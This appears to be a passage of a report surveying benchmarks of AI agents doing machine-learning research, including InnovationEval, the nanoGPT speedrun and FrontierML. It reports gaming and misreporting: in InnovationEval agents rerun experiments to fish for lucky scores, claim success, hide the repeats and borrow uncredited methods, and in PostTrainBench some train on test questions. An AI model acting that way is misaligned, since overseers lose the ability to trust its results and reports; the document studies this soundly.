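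Work inside companies may also differ from the tasks METR uses. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from general benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own AI use. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimates and the company figures don't measure quite the same thing, since employees choose which work to give a model and may keep the longest projects for themselves. Still, a gap this large is a strong reason not to read a benchmark horizon as the length of a real project that a model can take over.

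### InnovationEval: looking for a new training method

The research group Epoch AI built InnovationEval to test whether an agent can have a useful new idea and prove that it works, which nothing described above tests. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results.

The benchmark tests whether an agent can match a recent paper's improvement over the same baseline. The tested models hadn't seen the paper, and the agent may use a different method. The paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique for *post-training*, the stage that teaches a model to give good answers after it has learned from large amounts of text.

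In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that writes a faulty program may learn only that the whole attempt failed. SDPO uses more detailed feedback, such as an error message. After the model writes an answer, a copy of the model is given the feedback and recalculates the probability of each token in that answer. Training moves the original model, which doesn't see the feedback, towards those probabilities, so it learns which parts of the answer to change.

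Epoch asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to beat a strong existing method and gave each agent 3,000 GPU-hours. A standard MLE-bench run has 24, on a slower chip. The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look up the answer. They had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide when to stop.

Sol made a small improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods available to it. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline. But its method made training much slower, and part of the improvement came from changes that the task's rules didn't allow. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the permitted part, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

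Both agents nevertheless reported success. When their ideas failed, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. That score overstates how good the method is, just as the best of many validation scores does. Records of the runs show that both models knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

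The write-ups also gave long descriptions of new mechanisms that did little, and they barely acknowledged the existing work those mechanisms were based on. On MLE-bench, a false claim of success doesn't affect the score, because the grader checks only the predictions. In research, the write-up is part of the product, and a reader who can't trust it has to repeat much of the work.

Newer models came out before Epoch finished, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by reimplementing part of SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so even agents that knew the idea had trouble making it work.

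Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but note that models from a year earlier would have done much worse. There is good evidence that the agents failed this task, but the standard is very high. Researchers published SDPO because it worked, while many other human projects with the same goal presumably failed, so the agents are being compared with a success rather than a typical project. A typical research team with 3,000 GPU-hours might not match SDPO either, and giving several such teams the same task would show how far below people the agents are. The first version also covers only one discovery, and a different one could have suited the agents better.

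*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a related experiment that compared agents' work with particular human projects. Researchers who had written two unpublished AI papers wrote down their research questions, and agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use to answer them. The researchers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. Because the human papers were unpublished, no model could have memorized the answers. However, two papers are a small sample, and researchers may judge an unfamiliar approach to their own question harshly.

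### Does reusing a known recipe count?

Owen and Bye gave agents little credit for borrowed methods. Other benchmarks score the result regardless of where the method came from, and researchers disagree about how to interpret those scores.

In PostTrainBench, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten hours on one H100 to improve a small language model's score on a test, such as a mathematics competition. The best agent's models averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the small models' developers had trained for general use. Agents could search the web for methods, but some trained on the test questions or submitted a finished model they had downloaded. A sister benchmark, PreTrainBench, allows 16 H100s for 24 hours, or 384 GPU-hours instead of ten.

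There is a good case for risk assessments to count results that agents get by applying known techniques. Much of the work at an AI company is choosing among published techniques, combining them and getting them to run. If agents do this work faster, the company's models improve faster, even if the agents contribute no original ideas.

But a score earned with known methods doesn't show whether an agent can go beyond them. An agent might quickly close the gap between a weak baseline and the best published method, then make no further progress. It is therefore important to know how much published knowledge the baseline already includes. An agent can score well against an old baseline by updating it, much as agents on MLE-bench can beat a 2013 leaderboard with modern neural networks.

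The nanoGPT speedrun is a useful test because people have competed at it for years. The aim is to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 models on a version that focuses on the optimizer, the rule that changes a model's parameters during training. Runs in this version are scored by the number of training steps, with fewer being better. The published results imply a starting point of about 3,290 steps and a human record of about 2,600.

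| Model | Steps needed, after 24 hours of work | Steps needed, best result | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Agent time in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 (Prime Intellect's harness) | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
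| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,100 | 3,058 | 33.6% | 3.4 |

Without internet access, Fable 5 had closed about 41% of the gap after a day and doubled that by the end. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in the runs, and the techniques resembled published ones. The models had probably learned these in training, so removing internet access didn't make the task a test of invention.

The agents still had to find out which ingredients worked together, and some did this carefully. A training run's result depends partly on its random seed, the number that fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data. Some agents discovered that the result also varies slightly between runs with the same seed, because GPUs don't repeat every calculation exactly. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent could detect smaller differences between two recipes by comparing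 them on the same seed, without using more compute. In InnovationEval, the agents used their understanding of random variation to make a useless method look good.

The table also shows why results at a single time limit can mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro was ahead of Kimi K3 and Opus 4.8 after a day but finished behind both. Bespoke Labs found similar changes in rank with AutoResearchExam, which has 29 research tasks and measures how quickly an agent's solutions improve on a hidden test over 24 hours. Some of these changes may be luck, since Prime Intellect warns that its results vary a lot between runs. But Fable 5 and Opus 5 led whether Prime Intellect gave the models equal time, equal numbers of experiments or equal amounts of output, so they didn't lead just because they worked longer.

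### FrontierML: measuring progress without the official metric

The start-up Synthetic Sciences released the FrontierML benchmark in November 2026. Unlike the speedrun, it does not specify exactly what an agent should optimise. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes 25 open research challenges, such as training a language model without backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to change each parameter.

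An agent has 12 hours to develop a model or method, using H100 GPUs, tools for generating artificial data, and collections of papers and datasets. The benchmark then tests the result on a hidden evaluation. Because the agent can't see the criteria, it has to create its own measure of progress and decide how far to trust it.

MLE-bench agents know which metric the grader will use and can calculate it on validation data. An agent on FrontierML has to choose its own measure, and if it chooses a poor one, it may improve steadily on it for 12 hours without improving its grade. More computing power would only improve its score on that measure.

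Claude Fable 5.2 did best of the five models tested, with an average normalized score of 0.523, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. None of them reached the benchmark's high-performance level on any challenge. An agent can still average 0.523 by making reasonable progress on many problems without solving any of them well.

FrontierML comes with papers and datasets, so agents can reuse known methods here too. Because the evaluation is hidden, an agent still has to recognise which method suits the problem. Success would therefore show more than recall, but it wouldn't by itself show that the agent had discovered anything. Synthetic Sciences has released 15 of the challenges with full records of the agents' work, so outsiders can examine how the agents chose their measures and whether their methods were new. Future models may see those 15 challenges in training, though, so the ten unreleased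 ones will be the better test.

### From general contests to medical images and live search

Even when the problem and metric are given, success in one field may not carry over to another. In *ReX-MLE*, Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar (2026) built 20 tasks from medical imaging competitions. They tested the harnesses AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent with GPT-5 and models from the Gemini and Claude families. Most submissions ranked at the 0th percentile of the human entrants.

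Kenia and colleagues attribute the low ranks on ReX-MLE to both missing medical knowledge and engineering failures. A general inability of the harnesses or models to do machine learning can't be the whole explanation, because R&D-Agent with GPT-5 won medals in over a third of its MLE-bench runs. Medical scans can be three-dimensional and very large, and they need special preparation. Training also takes a long time, which leaves an agent fewer chances to correct a mistake. Image segmentation, or marking the exact outline of something in an image, is also a standard task in medical imaging, and o1-preview had already done poorly at it on MLE-bench.

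The human competitors may also differ. If a medical imaging contest attracts mainly specialist research groups, an equally good solution will rank lower than in a popular Kaggle contest with many casual entrants. A percentile of zero also doesn't show whether the agent just missed the weakest human entry or produced something useless. The tested models are more than a year older than current ones, so the gap may have narrowed.

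An industrial study from November 2026 went beyond a hidden test set by using a live test. Agents ran 1,097 experiments on a search ranker, the model that orders search results, and 325 of them (30%) met the standard for acceptance. The live test then showed a gain of 0.23%.

Many accepted experiments can still produce only a small overall gain. Several changes may correct the same weakness, so their combined benefit is smaller than the sum of their separate gains. A company has usually tuned a production system for years, which leaves less to improve than in a new Kaggle task. Gains on stored data can also shrink when real people use the product. On a large search service, a 0.23% gain may still be worth a lot of money, and it's stronger evidence of practical value than the number of accepted experiments.

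### Where the results conflict

The nanoGPT speedrun and InnovationEval gave the most sharply conflicting results. Fable 5 closed four fifths of the gap to the human record in the speedrun but achieved nothing on InnovationEval. Differences between the tasks explain this better than the backbone, which was the same in both, or a shortage of computing power, since the InnovationEval budget was a large 3,000 GPU-hours. Agents in the speedrun can test many small changes and make progress with known ingredients, whereas InnovationEval started from a strong baseline, and recombining old methods gained little.

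The models' order also changed, with Fable 5 far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on the speedrun but behind it on InnovationEval. This may mean very little, because Sol's permitted gain was small and a few research runs can't rank two models reliably.

METR's results on coding and on judgment differ for a similar reason. A model can immediately test whether a program runs faster, but it cannot quickly learn whether METR's staff will find a new evaluation useful. FrontierML suggests that newer models still have this difficulty, since even Fable 5.2 did not reach the high-performance level on any of its challenges. The 12-hour limit could also have contributed, and running the same challenges for several days would show how much.

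RE-Bench is the clearest case of the time budget explaining conflicting results, because the ranking changed while the tasks and participants stayed the same. For ReX-MLE, the type of task and the strength of the human competitors probably matter most, but the models tested are too old for the results to be a good guide to what agents can do in medical imaging now.

METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic and Epoch's negative answer can both be right, because the two groups asked different questions. AI can speed up research a great deal without doing all of it. If agents handle 60% of the work six times as fast and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole project takes 0.4 + 0.6 / 6, or half the original time. Research would be twice as fast even if every new idea still came from a person. Further acceleration would depend increasingly on the other 40%. If that part didn't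 get faster, research could become at most 2.5 times as fast, even if agents did everything else instantly.
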